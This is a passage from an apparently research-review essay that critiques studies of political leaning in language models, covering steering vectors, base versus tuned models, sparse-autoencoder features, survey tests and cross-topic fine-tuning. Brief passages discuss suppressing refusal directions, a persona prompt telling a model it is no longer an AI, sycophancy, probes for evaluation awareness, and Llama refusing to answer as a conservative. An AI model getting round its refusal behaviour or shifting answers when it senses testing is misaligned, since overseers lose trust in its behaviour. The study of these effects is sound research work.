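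Later work has confirmed that steering can reduce bias but can also have side effects. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues used the BBQ benchmark to tune steering vectors for eight kinds of social bias. The vectors improved results by 12.8% on BBQ but by only 1% on another benchmark, StereoSet. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that feature steering made Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini refuse more harmless requests and do worse on tests of factual recall and reasoning.

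*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) is the broadest comparison. It tested 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using up to 500 mostly non-political concepts. The table shows three methods on the smaller model. A language model gave each text three scores from 0 to 2, for how clearly it expressed the concept, how relevant it was to the request and how fluent it was. The other languages are Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

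| Change from the unsteered model | Prompting | Difference of averages | A-PSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in the concept, English | 0.96 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| Loss of relevance, English | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Loss of relevance, other languages | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Loss of fluency, English | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Loss of fluency, other languages | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.05 |

A-PSR, the method from *Steer Like the LLM* that steers every layer, expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did but made the answers less relevant. Across their wider set of tests, Yang and colleagues found no steering method that beat prompting on the target without causing more side effects overall. The simple difference of averages, the kind of vector that Gurgurov and colleagues used for the Political Compass, did poorly on both the target and side effects.

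Fluency scores also miss changes in a text's style and reasoning. *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (Adarsh, Huang and colleagues, 2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two similar-sized models toward or away from 11 behaviours, including opposing LGBTQ rights. A language model then scored 15 qualities of the text, such as formality and use of evidence. Steering made the text significantly more ambiguous in 94% of tests and more contradictory in 91%. Formality fell in 46% and rose in 30%. Perplexity, a common measure of how unexpected a text's words are, was at most moderately related to any of these qualities.

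Many kinds of steering change a model's register, so Tam's changes of register may be a general effect of steering. Contradictions like the one in Llama-2's steered statement on same-sex marriage may be, too. Adarsh and colleagues could often undo an unwanted change by adding a second vector. This restored the original score in 78% of cases and kept the intended behaviour in about 93%, but they tried it only on texts where steering had moved a quality from one end of the scale to the other.

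### What a political steering study should report

To call a vector political, researchers need to show that it moves political stance more than other vectors of the same length do. The comparison should include random directions and meaningful ones, such as anger, formality and agreement. Researchers should test every vector and the unsteered model on the same prompts in the same format. Raters who don't know which vector, if any, was applied should score every output, and the paper should report reversals and unusable answers along with the average shift.

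The vector should also change the model's political stance more than it changes anything else about its output. Testing this requires opposite statements on each issue, non-political prompts, and measures of factual accuracy, fluency and invented sources. The choice of texts used to build the vector can help limit side effects. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) isolated moral concepts by contrasting moral violations with breaches of social convention described in the same format. Using left-wing and right-wing texts matched for topic, length and tone would similarly help isolate political stance.

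Finally, researchers should measure the strength of the push in a natural unit, such as the gap between the parties' average scores. In Tam's follow-up, the largest push along the party direction moved the score by 12, about 70 times that gap. A vector might change only political stance at one or two times the gap but disrupt much else at 70 times, so researchers should also report the range of strengths over which its effect stays political.

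## Base models compared with instruction-tuned models

A political leaning from pre-training should already be present in the base model, while one from instruction tuning should appear only afterwards. Researchers can check by measuring both versions of a model in the same way. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam compared the internal representations of the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Other researchers have compared the answers of base and tuned models.

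### The same prompts before and after tuning

Tam gave the base and instruction-tuned versions the same 84 unfinished sentences and scored the layer 18 activation for each sentence along the party direction from *The Amplifying Mirror*. Positive scores are Republican.

| Party score over 84 prompts | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Range | 1.753 | 0.399 |
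| Average | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.070 |

The text changed as well. "The Heritage Foundation promotes" had the base model's highest score, and the base model completed it in the voice of that conservative think tank. "The ACLU fights for" (the American Civil Liberties Union) had the lowest, and the base model continued it as "we". The tuned model described both organisations from the outside and listed their positions. Other prompts show the same contrast:

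| Prompt | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion access in America should be | "a right, not a privilege" | Calls the topic complex and begins listing arguments |
| Medicare for All would | "be a disaster for the American people" | Describes the proposal |
| Donald Trump's presidency was | "a disaster for the environment" | Starts a list of key aspects |
| DEI programs in the federal government are | Calls them a good idea and a legal obligation | Describes the programs' aims |
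| The best way to cook a steak is | Cooking advice | Cooking advice |

The base model's completions favor a political side, but not always the same one. This is expected of a model that continues documents, because some openings sound like a conservative column and others like a campaign leaflet. The completions are therefore poor evidence that the base model has a stance of its own.

The range depends on only two prompts, and the Heritage Foundation prompt is an outlier. Without it, the base model's standard deviation would fall to about 0.20, which is still almost three times the tuned model's. The narrowing is therefore real, though its cause is less clear.

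### A direction learned from the tuned model

Tam derived the party direction from the tuned model's activations on tweets and didn't fit a probe to the base model. The base model's scores therefore can't be read as partisan, as Tam acknowledges in a footnote.

The size of the scores supports this caution. Republican tweets averaged 0.080 in the tuned model, with a standard deviation of 0.097, so the Heritage Foundation prompt scored 12 standard deviations above the average Republican tweet. A four-word prompt naming a think tank is unlikely to be that much more Republican than Republicans' own tweets. Something else in the base model's activations probably also affects the score, and the narrowing may partly reflect a change in that other factor.

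Fitting a separate probe to each version would help. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared such probes for a non-political property, whether a model represents that someone is testing it. The paper used OLMo, a family of open models with published versions from several stages of training. Probes from three stages after pre-training had almost the same direction, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998. The base model's direction had a cosine similarity with these of 0.72 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 in the 32-billion-parameter model.

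So tuning adjusted an existing direction. But a similarity of 0.72 means that only about half of the tuned direction's squared length (0.72² = 0.52) lies along the base model's direction. If tuning changed the party direction as much, Tam's base scores would reflect a good deal besides party.

Other work makes it plausible that pre-training creates political structure. Kim and colleagues found that the most predictive attention heads in Llama-2's chat model and Vicuna, which share a base model, overlap, and He and colleagues steered two base models using political features. Tam's comparison does not measure how much that structure changed.

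### Why the policy features were silent

The five political features in Tam's dictionary fired occasionally in the base model. Feature 9036, for attacks on the Biden administration, fired on the Heritage Foundation prompt, and feature 12677, for social justice, fired on six prompts, including the one about abortion. In the tuned model, none of the five fired on any of the 84 prompts.

The tuned model also used fewer features across all the prompts, 244 compared with the base model's 706. On a typical prompt, the two models shared only 18 of their 64 active features. Tam concludes that the policy features are completely inactive after tuning.

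That conclusion is too broad. Tam trained the dictionary on the tuned model's activations and identified the five features from the tweets that activated them most, so the features do activate in the tuned model on suitable tweets.

The five features could also have stayed silent on all 84 prompts by chance. With 64 of 32,768 features active at a time, the expected number of prompts on which an average feature fires is only 0.16 out of 84. If five average features fired independently, they would all stay silent about 44% of the time. Political features should fire more often than average on political prompts, so the result is still informative. The base model's activity is hard to interpret because the dictionary wasn't trained on any base activations, so some features may fire there without their usual meaning.

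Chat formatting could explain much of the difference. Software normally wraps a message to a tuned model in template tokens, which *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) defines as special tokens that separate the user's messages from the model's responses. Tam doesn't mention a template, but the tuned model's output suggests one was used, because it restates the topic in a new sentence, as an assistant would, while the base model continues the sentence it was given.

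With a template, every prompt ends in the same few tokens. If Tam read the activation at the last token, as in the tweet study, the base model's activations came from different words, such as "would", "was" and "promotes", while the tuned model's activations all came from the same formatting token. That difference alone could narrow the range of scores and reduce the number of features in use. Running the tuned model again without the template would show how much of the effect remains.

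A crosscoder would compare the features more fairly. As *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) explains, it learns one dictionary from both models' activations and gives each feature two vectors, one for the base model and one for the tuned model. The comparison uses their lengths:

ratio = base length / (base length + tuned length)

A ratio near 1 means only the base model has the feature, and a ratio near 0.5 means both models have it. A ratio near 0.5 for an anti-Biden feature would be good evidence that tuning hadn't deleted it.

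### The "Republican" offset

Tam broke down the tuned model's average score of 0.169 and found that most of it came from the dictionary's constant and from feature 32143, which tracks formal, numbered prose. The score therefore isn't evidence of a conservative stance.

The breakdown doesn't fully explain why tuning raised the average. Subtracting the constant, which is 0.114 for both models, leaves −0.013 for the base model and 0.055 for the tuned one, a difference of 0.068. Feature 32143 adds about 0.03 per prompt in the tuned model. Tam doesn't report whether it is active in the base model, but if it isn't, it would account for roughly half of the difference.

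Even that share is uncertain. Tam calculates the contribution using an alignment of 0.027 between the feature and the party direction, but the steering results imply 0.073 (a shift of 0.44 from a push of 6). Tam may have scaled the feature's vector differently in the two calculations.

### Equal pushes, different text

Tam then steered both models on 12 prompts, using the full party direction and five features, two for policy and three for style. The printed examples all use the policy features at a strength of 6. Steering along feature 9036 made the base model call federal DEI programs "a joke", while the tuned model kept describing their aims. Steering along feature 19268, for progressive advocacy, made the base model call them "a moral imperative", and the tuned model's text again stayed descriptive.

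From this, Tam concludes that tuning cuts the causal path between partisan directions and the text. Tam also argues that the representations still respond, since each push moved the party score equally in both models. But this is true by arithmetic, because adding the same vector changes the score by the same amount in any model.

The examples also show less change than they seem to. Without steering, the base model already supported DEI programs and abortion access, so steering it in a progressive direction only strengthened its position or added detail. Among the printed examples, only feature 9036 reversed the model's stance, on the DEI prompt.

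The larger difficulty is that Tam's earlier pushes did make the tuned model's text partisan. The table gives the size of each push as a multiple of 0.166, the gap between the two parties' average tweet scores.

| Push | Change in party score | In party gaps | Effect on the tuned model's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 9036, strength 6 | 1.46 | 9 | Stays balanced |
| Feature 19268, strength 6 | −1.28 | 8 | Stays balanced |
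| Party direction, strength 6 | 12 | 72 | Not shown |
| Party direction, 15–30% of the activation's length (earlier paper) | Not reported | Unknown | Often partisan |

The two papers may have used similar steering strengths. Tam doesn't report the length of the activations, but if it was between 20 and 40, a push of 6 would be 15% to 30% of that length.

Feature 9036 and the party direction are different directions. If the pushes were equally long, the ratio of 1.46 to 12 gives a cosine similarity of 0.12 between them. The tuned model could therefore respond to the party direction without responding to this feature. Tam also pushed both models along the full direction as a control, and the text from that condition would be the most useful comparison.

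### Disconnected or only less likely

Tam reconciles the two papers by arguing that tuning taught the model not to use its partisan structure under normal conditions, and that steering bypasses this training. That is possible, but if strong enough steering still changes the output, then tuning weakened the link between that structure and the output without removing it.

The path might not be weaker. Bigelow and colleagues describe steering as a change in odds, which suggests a simpler explanation. Suppose the base model produces partisan text half the time and the tuned model 1% of the time. Steering that multiplies the odds of partisan text by 10 raises the first figure to 91% and the second to only 9%. A few printed examples would then make the base model look partisan and the tuned one balanced, although steering multiplied the odds by the same factor in both. Increasing the strength would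 help to separate the explanations, because if tuning had cut the path, the model would produce no partisan text at any strength that left the text coherent.

The evidence that tuning didn't delete the partisan structure is much stronger. In the tuned model, a probe can identify a tweet's party with an AUC of 0.935, and steering along the party direction can change the text. Tam sees the same pattern in earlier research on toxicity and safety training, and suggests that current methods generally disconnect such structure without removing it. The same question of whether training removes or only disconnects the structure applies to Chinese models that avoid censored topics.

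In one study, by contrast, tuning seems to have created or greatly strengthened the internal structure. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examined seven ways in which a misleading cue, such as a suggested answer, can sway a model. It gave base and tuned models byte-identical prompts, so that only the weights differed. The tuned models had directions that controlled each bias. The base models almost never followed the cues, and only the suggested answer left a clear trace in their activations.

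### When the left lean appears in answers

Comparisons of answers don't require a shared direction, and they cover more models. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, gave policy questions from a large US survey to the base and tuned versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They placed the models' and human respondents' answers on the same scale, from −5 (strongly Democratic) to 5 (strongly Republican).

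Most base models scored near the centre. On the 2022 questions, the tuned models scored around −2.75, close to the average of −3.06 for people who called themselves strong Democrats. Tuning moved Qwen 3.4 points to the left, Falcon 2.9 and Llama 1.0. The 2024 questions gave similar results. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that tuning introduces or greatly amplifies the left leaning. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) also found base models near the centre and tuned ones further left.

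However, a base model may score near the centre because it is unable to answer the questions. Aldahoul and colleagues excluded a fourth model, Mistral Nemo, because its base version always picked whichever option came first. The other three gave mostly the same answers when the options were swapped. But a model that answered "Support" to nearly everything would also pass that check, and it would score near the centre on a balanced set of questions. The base models expressed a near-even mix of liberal and conservative positions, which could be a result of this tendency to agree. Asking each question in two opposite versions would test for it.

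Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, made the comparison more stable by putting human survey answers in the prompt as examples, which gives a base model a pattern to continue. They too found that tuning can change the direction of a model's bias.

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* gives pre-training a larger role. It asked the base and tuned versions of OLMo 3 7B about 239 policy statements from European voting-advice tools, rewording and repeating each one to collect 2,160 answers. The base model already leaned the same way as the tuned versions on the eight policy issues, but more weakly. The two accounts are compatible, since a model with weak left-wing leanings on most issues would also score near the centre on a single scale.

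The training data fit this picture of a weak lean that tuning strengthens:

| OLMo 3 training stage | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one | Correlation with the model's stances |
|---|---|---|
| Main pre-training | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| Direct preference optimization | 4.46 | 0.93 |

The correlations can't show which stage produced the leaning, because they cover only eight issues and all the datasets lean the same way on those issues. Changing the data and retraining the model would test this more directly.

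In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' stances through the tuning stages, starting from Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They asked the models open-ended questions throughout training and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, opposed or neutral on the topic.

The effect of supervised fine-tuning depended heavily on the data. After training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, the smallest Llama's average probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. After training on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, that probability rose by only 0.01, while the probability of supporting immigration rose by 0.15.

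Preference training on a standard dataset generally had less effect. Across three topics and three training methods, it lowered the probability of a neutral answer by 0.05 to 0.24. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small changes to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers often expressed similar values. When they built a dataset whose answers differed clearly in values, preference training did change the models' stances.

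Tam's subtitle attributes the neutral manner to RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between answers). But Tam compared only the base and final models, and Llama 3.1 was also tuned to imitate example answers. Bhatia and colleagues' results show that such imitation can be enough to teach a model to hedge.

### Forced choices and open prompts

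The tuned Llama looked balanced in Tam's study, while most questionnaire studies find that tuned models lean left. Tam attributes the difference to the test format. Forced-choice tests make a model choose one answer, and its default choices may happen to match the answers that the tests count as progressive. Open prompts let it present both sides. If Tam is right, the left lean could be an artefact of the tests.

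A tendency to agree with whatever the test states can't explain a left-leaning result. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* counted 36 right-leaning statements on the Political Compass and only 20 left-leaning ones, so a model that tended to agree would look right-wing. Requiring a model to choose an answer also doesn't make it choose the left-leaning one. If its answers lean left across many questions and wordings, that pattern needs an explanation, even if the same model hedges when it can.

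One way to test Tam's account is to offer models a neutral option. *Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) asked models for their stance on politicians' posts from X and let them answer "support", "oppose", "neutral" or "not sure".

| Share of neutral answers | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 11.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.1% | 22.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 5.1% | 16.2% |

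Tuning made all three models more neutral, as Tam would expect. But the tuned Llama, which Tam also studied, still gave a non-neutral answer almost nine times out of ten, even though it was allowed to stay neutral. To stay neutral, it apparently also needs a prompt that doesn't ask for its stance, so Tam is right that the format matters a great deal.

An answer can present both sides and still favor one by giving it more arguments or more words, or by putting it first. Tam doesn't report blind ratings of the tuned model's answers, and the printed extract on abortion ends soon after it introduces the arguments on one side.

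In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) measured this kind of imbalance in 6,645 answers by eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. For 28 contested questions, they used a list of the main arguments on each side, mostly written by a professional debater. They checked which arguments each answer asserted, which ones remained when the answer had to be short, and how many words each argument received.

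By all three measures, every model favoured the libertarian side on social questions and the left on economic ones. The list has slightly more arguments on those sides, so the researchers also compared each model with that baseline. Only nine of the questions had a clear economic left and right. A model may also give an argument more space because the argument is stronger or harder to explain.

Models can also argue one side more firmly than the other. In Amayuelas and colleagues' multilingual study, the models hedged more when arguing against a position than when arguing for it, by an average of 0.43 points on a five-point scale. The gap appeared in all 16 languages. The positions included both left-wing and right-wing ones, so the gap isn't a political lean in itself.

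Neither of these studies included Llama 3.1 8B. Applying Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's measures to the model's full answers to Tam's prompts would show whether those answers are balanced in substance or only in layout.

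## Tests of how deep a political leaning goes

A tuned model that picks a side on a questionnaire may hedge in open-ended text, so a single set of answers is weak evidence of a built-in leaning. Researchers have also tried challenging a model's answers with arguments, counting the political features available to it, and fine-tuning it on one issue to see whether its answers on other issues change. These three tests are based on different ideas of depth, and the first two can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

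### Answers under argument

In 2025, Kabir, Esterling and Dong tested 12 models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on the 19 economic statements in the Political Compass. Eight of the models leaned left. Right-leaning models were hard to find, so the researchers made three of the other four by fine-tuning Llama models on right-wing answers. They asked each model for its opinion of a statement, then asked again with an argument for or against the statement in the prompt. They called the opinion a true belief if it stayed the same and pretending if it changed.

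Without a persona, the left-leaning models kept their position on 48% of the statements and the right-leaning models on 58%. The researchers then repeated the test with a left-wing and a right-wing persona and reported that the models behaved consistently on 58% to 95% of the statements.

The standard behind that range is loose. A model counts as consistent on a statement if it holds a left-wing position in at least one of the three settings and never holds a right-wing one, or the reverse. It can change its answer in the other two. Suppose a model chose every answer by coin toss, both before and after the argument. In each setting, it would hold a left-wing position 25% of the time and a right-wing one 25% of the time. Over three settings, it would hold no position on 12.5% of the statements and contradictory positions on 28%, so it would count as consistent on the remaining 59%. The better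 evidence against random answers is that the real models held contradictory positions on at most 16% of the statements.

An answer may also change for reasons other than the argument. Osman and colleagues list earlier findings that a model's measured position can shift with paraphrasing, answer format, the order of the labels and the model version. Kabir, Esterling and Dong also sampled several answers to each statement and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. They found that this spread distinguished changed opinions from stable ones with an AUC of up to 0.78, and infer that models pretend where they are uncertain. But an answer that varies from one sample to the next will often differ before and after an argument, even if the argument has no effect. Repeating the question after a neutral paragraph of the same length would show how often that happens.

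Factual questions provide another baseline. *Who Flips?* (2026) measures how often models abandon a correct answer after reading a coherent argument for a wrong one, with no social pressure such as "Are you sure?" If a model gives up correct answers as readily as it gives up its support for progressive taxation, the political shift reflects general persuadability and isn't evidence that its politics are shallow.

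*Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) put models through long adversarial dialogues and distinguishes two ways of giving in, endorsing the opposite position and withdrawing the original one without taking another. Newer flagship models often resisted better, for example by pointing out the manipulative premise. Kabir, Esterling and Dong's agree-or-disagree coding can't record a withdrawal, which is how a hedging model would probably respond. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) used very brief arguments and warns that fuller evidence might move models further.

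Results from small models may not carry over to the leading ones. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) estimated a single degree of belief from a model's outputs and used it to predict the model's responses to new prompts. The predictions generally worked better for more capable models. The study tested whether "belief" is a useful description of behaviour, and was not specific to politics.

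### Adopting an ideology or imitating one

A single answer rarely shows whether a model is pretending. When Kabir, Esterling and Dong had left-leaning models write as right-wingers, GPT-4o recognised only 9% of the answers as pretence. A score based on an honesty direction in the models' activations was also unreliable.

In *Adopting Beliefs or Superficial Mimicry?* (2025), Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos fine-tuned separate versions of three small models (Phi-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B) for five American positions, from "Progressive-Left" to "Conservative-Right". The training tasks included answering questions in the manner of real politicians and ranking statements by ideology. They then tested the tuned versions without naming the position, and compared them with untuned models that were told which position to take. A model that keeps its position without a reminder and applies it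 to a new task has arguably learned more than the vocabulary of that position.

Fine-tuning changed the models' questionnaire answers. On a test scored from −100 to 100, the gap between the two extreme positions was 4 points for prompted models and 28 for tuned ones. Neighbouring positions stayed close together. On the Political Compass's economic axis, which runs from −10 to 10, the two left-wing versions differed by 1.0 point and the two right-wing ones by 1.9. Neither difference was statistically significant.

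The new task was to decide whether to co-sponsor each of 1,000 bills in Congress. The researchers used these choices to place each model among real members. The paper's stated standard for success is landing within one standard deviation of the average member with the model's assigned position. The tuned and prompted models each met this standard in 7 of 15 cases. The paper's table lists 13 successes for the tuned models and 8 for the prompted ones, apparently because it uses a looser cutoff. Both kinds of model put the five positions in the right order.

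On the one task that went beyond the training, naming the position in the prompt worked about as well as fine-tuning. The prompts also gave the sponsor's party, so a model could do fairly well by backing one party's bills without considering their content. The study shows that fine-tuning can change a model's default answers, but it gives little reason to think that the tuned models had adopted an ideology in any sense that the prompted models had not.

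### Feature richness and refusal

*When Models Refuse* (Kabir, 2025; last revised June 2026) defines depth differently. Under its definition, a model has "ideological depth" if it can follow political instructions without failing and has many internal features for political ideas. Kabir compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Gemma-2-9B-IT on 126 questions, each with a liberal and a conservative answer. The study used nine conditions, combining each persona option (none, liberal or conservative) with each argument option (none, liberal or conservative).

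Personas moved both models more than arguments did. Gemma readily adopted either persona, while Llama often refused to answer as a conservative, especially on contentious social topics. Steering also shifted Gemma more than Llama. In a preliminary test across layers, it lowered Gemma's probability of a liberal answer from nearly 100% to 45%, but Llama's only from 96% to 80%. When Kabir steered Llama toward conservative answers, the result was mostly more refusals.

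Kabir explains the difference by the models' features, using public sparse autoencoders with about 131,000 features each.

| Measure | Gemma | Llama | Gemma ÷ Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features active on at least one of the 126 statements | 18,458 | 4,412 | 4.2 |
| Average number active per statement | Not reported | Not reported | 7.3 |
| Features that fire more often on one side's answers | 368 | 157 | 2.3 |
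| Features that fire more strongly on one side's answers | 334 | 167 | 2.0 |
| Average effect of a feature on the output | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.1 |
| Largest effect of a feature on the output | 0.88 | 0.25 | 3.6 |

The 7.3 ratio counts every feature that fired on the statements, whatever its theme, although the abstract describes it as a ratio of political features. Gemma had about twice as many features as Llama that distinguished the two sides' answers. Its average feature had less effect on the output than Llama's, and its advantage came from a few very strong features.

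Even the twofold difference may come partly from the autoencoders. Llama's was trained on the base model, but Kabir applied it to the tuned one, so it may miss features that tuning added or changed. The number of features active at once also depends on how developers train an autoencoder. Tam's, for example, allowed exactly 64. Kabir matches the two autoencoders for size and broadly similar training text, but doesn't mention matching them for the number of active features.

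Kabir also had GPT-4o-mini guess each statement's topic from descriptions of the active features. It usually failed with Llama's features and did much better with Gemma's. The descriptions came from Neuronpedia, so Llama's worse result could be due to vague descriptions rather than poor features.

### Whether refusal means inability

Kabir concludes that Llama refuses because it lacks the representations needed to reason as a conservative. The best evidence is that Gemma's refusals rose sharply on most topics when Kabir set 71 of its most important political features to zero.

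This shows that damaging Gemma's activations can cause refusals. To show that losing political content caused them, Kabir would also need to remove 71 equally active features unrelated to politics, and he reports no such control. The ablated model sometimes failed to follow instructions at all, which Kabir acknowledges may reflect a broader loss of ability. Even if missing features can cause refusals in Gemma, Llama's refusals may have another cause.

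Other studies suggest that Llama can write conservative text. Tam could identify political party from the same tuned model's activations and steer it into attacking Medicare for All. He and colleagues steered the base versions of both models to the right and succeeded slightly more often with Llama than with Gemma. If the base model can write conservative text, the tuned model more likely refuses because tuning taught it to than because it lacks the ability. The persona prompt begins by telling the model that it is no longer an AI, which might itself trigger a refusal, but the liberal persona begins the same way and led to fewer refusals.

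A direct test would suppress the refusals. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that steering along any of several refusal directions controls whether a model refuses. If Llama gave coherent conservative answers with such a direction suppressed, it already had the ability to do so. If its answers were confused or liberal, Kabir's explanation would be much more plausible. Because only two models were compared, any of the many other differences between Llama and Gemma could also explain the result.

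### Firmness and range

Kabir's two studies use "depth" for nearly opposite properties. In the 2025 study with Esterling and Dong, a position is deep if the model keeps it when challenged, while in *When Models Refuse*, a model is deep if it can argue for either side on request. A good debating coach can also argue for either side, with or without firm views. Firmness would be a clearer name for the first property, and range for the second.

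This conflict appears in the second study, where Gemma moved further to the right than Llama under conservative personas and steering, but its answers varied more when Kabir added arguments. Gemma therefore had more range but less firmness. Llama's steadiness isn't clear evidence of conviction, because on some topics it repeatedly refused to answer or gave liberal answers.

*Navigating the digital spectrum* interprets range more modestly, treating a model's response to personas as evidence that the model understands the questionnaire. The models it tested almost always answered but followed some personas much better than others, so a model can have limited range without refusing to answer. The paper also warns that a small model near the centre may simply have a weak ideological signal, in which case it would have neither range nor a centrist position.

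Models are trained to follow instructions, which complicates measuring how firmly they hold a view. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) points out that when a model argues against its earlier answer in a debate, Kabir, Esterling and Dong's measure could count this as shallow belief, although the model may only be trying to win.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller definition of depth, developed for false facts that researchers had implanted in models. It counts a belief as deep if the belief carries over to related questions, survives scrutiny and direct challenge, and resembles genuine knowledge when measured with a linear probe. The first two criteria apply easily to politics. The third is harder to apply because researchers have no set of opinions already known to be a model's own to compare a new one with.

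### Fine-tuning on one topic and testing the others

If a leaning is general, changing it on one issue should change it on others. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* tested this on four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers used about 6,000 questions on crime, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science, each with a left-wing and a right-wing answer. For each topic, they fine-tuned one copy of a model on the left-wing answers and another on the right-wing ones.

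To find the neurons responsible, they ran both copies on the same text and scored each neuron in the feed-forward layers:

score = √(average of (activation in right-wing copy − activation in left-wing copy)²)

They kept the top 5% of neurons for each of six topics. They classed the neurons on all six lists, about 4.35% of the total, as general political neurons, and the rest of each list, about 0.65% of the total, as topic-specific. Even a neuron on five of the six lists counted as topic-specific.

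Six random lists would have almost no neurons in common, so the overlap isn't due to chance, but it may not be political either. Neurons whose activations vary widely tend to score higher, and those neurons might differ between any two fine-tuned copies of a model. Comparing a copy tuned to write formally with one tuned to write casually would show whether the same neurons score highly again.

The patching experiment recorded the chosen neurons' activations in a right-wing copy of the model and inserted them into the original model as it wrote. Patching the general neurons moved the original model to the right across topics. Most of these neurons are in the top layers, close to the output, so the inserted activations may carry the right-wing copy's word choices as well as any general stance.

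The freezing experiment has a better control. The researchers again fine-tuned the models on right-wing answers, but kept the general neurons' weights fixed. In the control, they froze randomly chosen neurons instead. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) change in Llama-3.1-8B's stance, on a scale from −1 to 1, across the five topics left out of the training.

| Training topic | Ordinary fine-tuning | General neurons frozen | Random neurons frozen |
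|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.847 | 0.433 | 0.907 |
| Race | 0.517 | 0.278 | 0.717 |
| Economy | 0.682 | 0.439 | 0.717 |
| Immigration | 0.679 | 0.479 | 0.691 |
| Gender | 0.499 | 0.396 | 0.514 |
| Science | 0.547 | 0.505 | 0.577 |
| Average | 0.629 | 0.422 | 0.687 |

Training a model on one topic also greatly shifted its political leaning on the others. Freezing the general neurons reduced this spread by a third on average, but hardly at all when the training topic was science. (The paper's figure of 20.6% appears to be the absolute difference between the averages, 0.207.) Freezing random neurons didn't reduce the spread, so the choice of neurons matters.

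Freezing more neurons also made the method less effective. With crime as the training topic, the change on other topics rose from 0.433 to 0.703 when the researchers froze the top 25% of neurons instead of the top 5%. The larger set includes every neuron in the smaller one, so freezing it should have blocked at least as much of the change if fine-tuning acted mainly through those neurons. Fine-tuning can evidently shift a model's general stance through other weights.

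The prompts may have encouraged the leaning to spread across topics. They called for an answer "reflecting a leaning perspective" without specifying the direction, and GPT-4o-mini had to label each answer left or right, with no neutral option. A model could learn from the crime questions that "leaning" means right-leaning, then apply that meaning to every topic.

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) found the same effect in a larger model with a different design. After OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on left-leaning or right-leaning answers about economics, its answers on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste shifted in the same political direction. The effect also appeared in Google's Gemma-3 and in tests that didn't rely on an AI judge. Accuracy on school mathematics problems stayed within one percentage point of the original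 model's.

Graham and colleagues also put the training examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. This shifted the answers in the same direction but by a smaller amount. Fine-tuning also produced extreme outputs, such as endorsements of political violence, that were unlike anything in the training data.

The prompting result suggests one explanation for the spread across issues. A few conservative answers about tax are good evidence that their author is conservative, and a model that has learned which opinions go together can answer as that author would on crime or art. The spread would then show how well the model knows which opinions people tend to hold together, and its own default answers could still be a loose mixture.

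### Whether the default answers form one leaning

Aldahoul and colleagues checked this by measuring how consistently models take one side. They coded each answer to 46 survey questions as 1 if conservative and −1 if liberal, then calculated the variance of each model's answers. With this coding,

variance = 1 − (average answer)²

The variance runs from 0, for a model that always takes the same side, to 1, for a model that splits evenly. The models averaged 0.60, which corresponds to taking the same side on about 82% of the questions. Strong partisans were at 0.61, and the median voter was at 0.79, which corresponds to about 73%. The base models tested were no more consistent than the median voter, so tuning seems to make a model's positions more coherent as well as move them left.

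The remaining answers show more than random variation around a moderate position. Mistral Large was liberal on health care, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing. Across all models and issues, about half of the positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's.

The models were less coherent when they voted on 1,221 bills in Congress and 1,749 Supreme Court cases. Aldahoul and colleagues coded each vote by whether it matched the usual Republican or the usual Democratic position. The median variance was 0.66 for bills, which corresponds to siding with one party about 79% of the time, and 0.99 for cases, which corresponds to about 55%. Only the court votes were close to an even split, although they describe both that way.

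Real legislators and justices had much lower variances, 0.19 and 0.30, but those figures measure loyalty to their own side, so the comparison is loose. Aldahoul and colleagues point out that the text of a bill or case rarely makes clear which side is the conservative one. The scattered votes could therefore mean that the models lean consistently only when they can recognise the partisan positions. A model applying general principles should vote more consistently, although many court cases involve technical questions that don't divide people by ideology.

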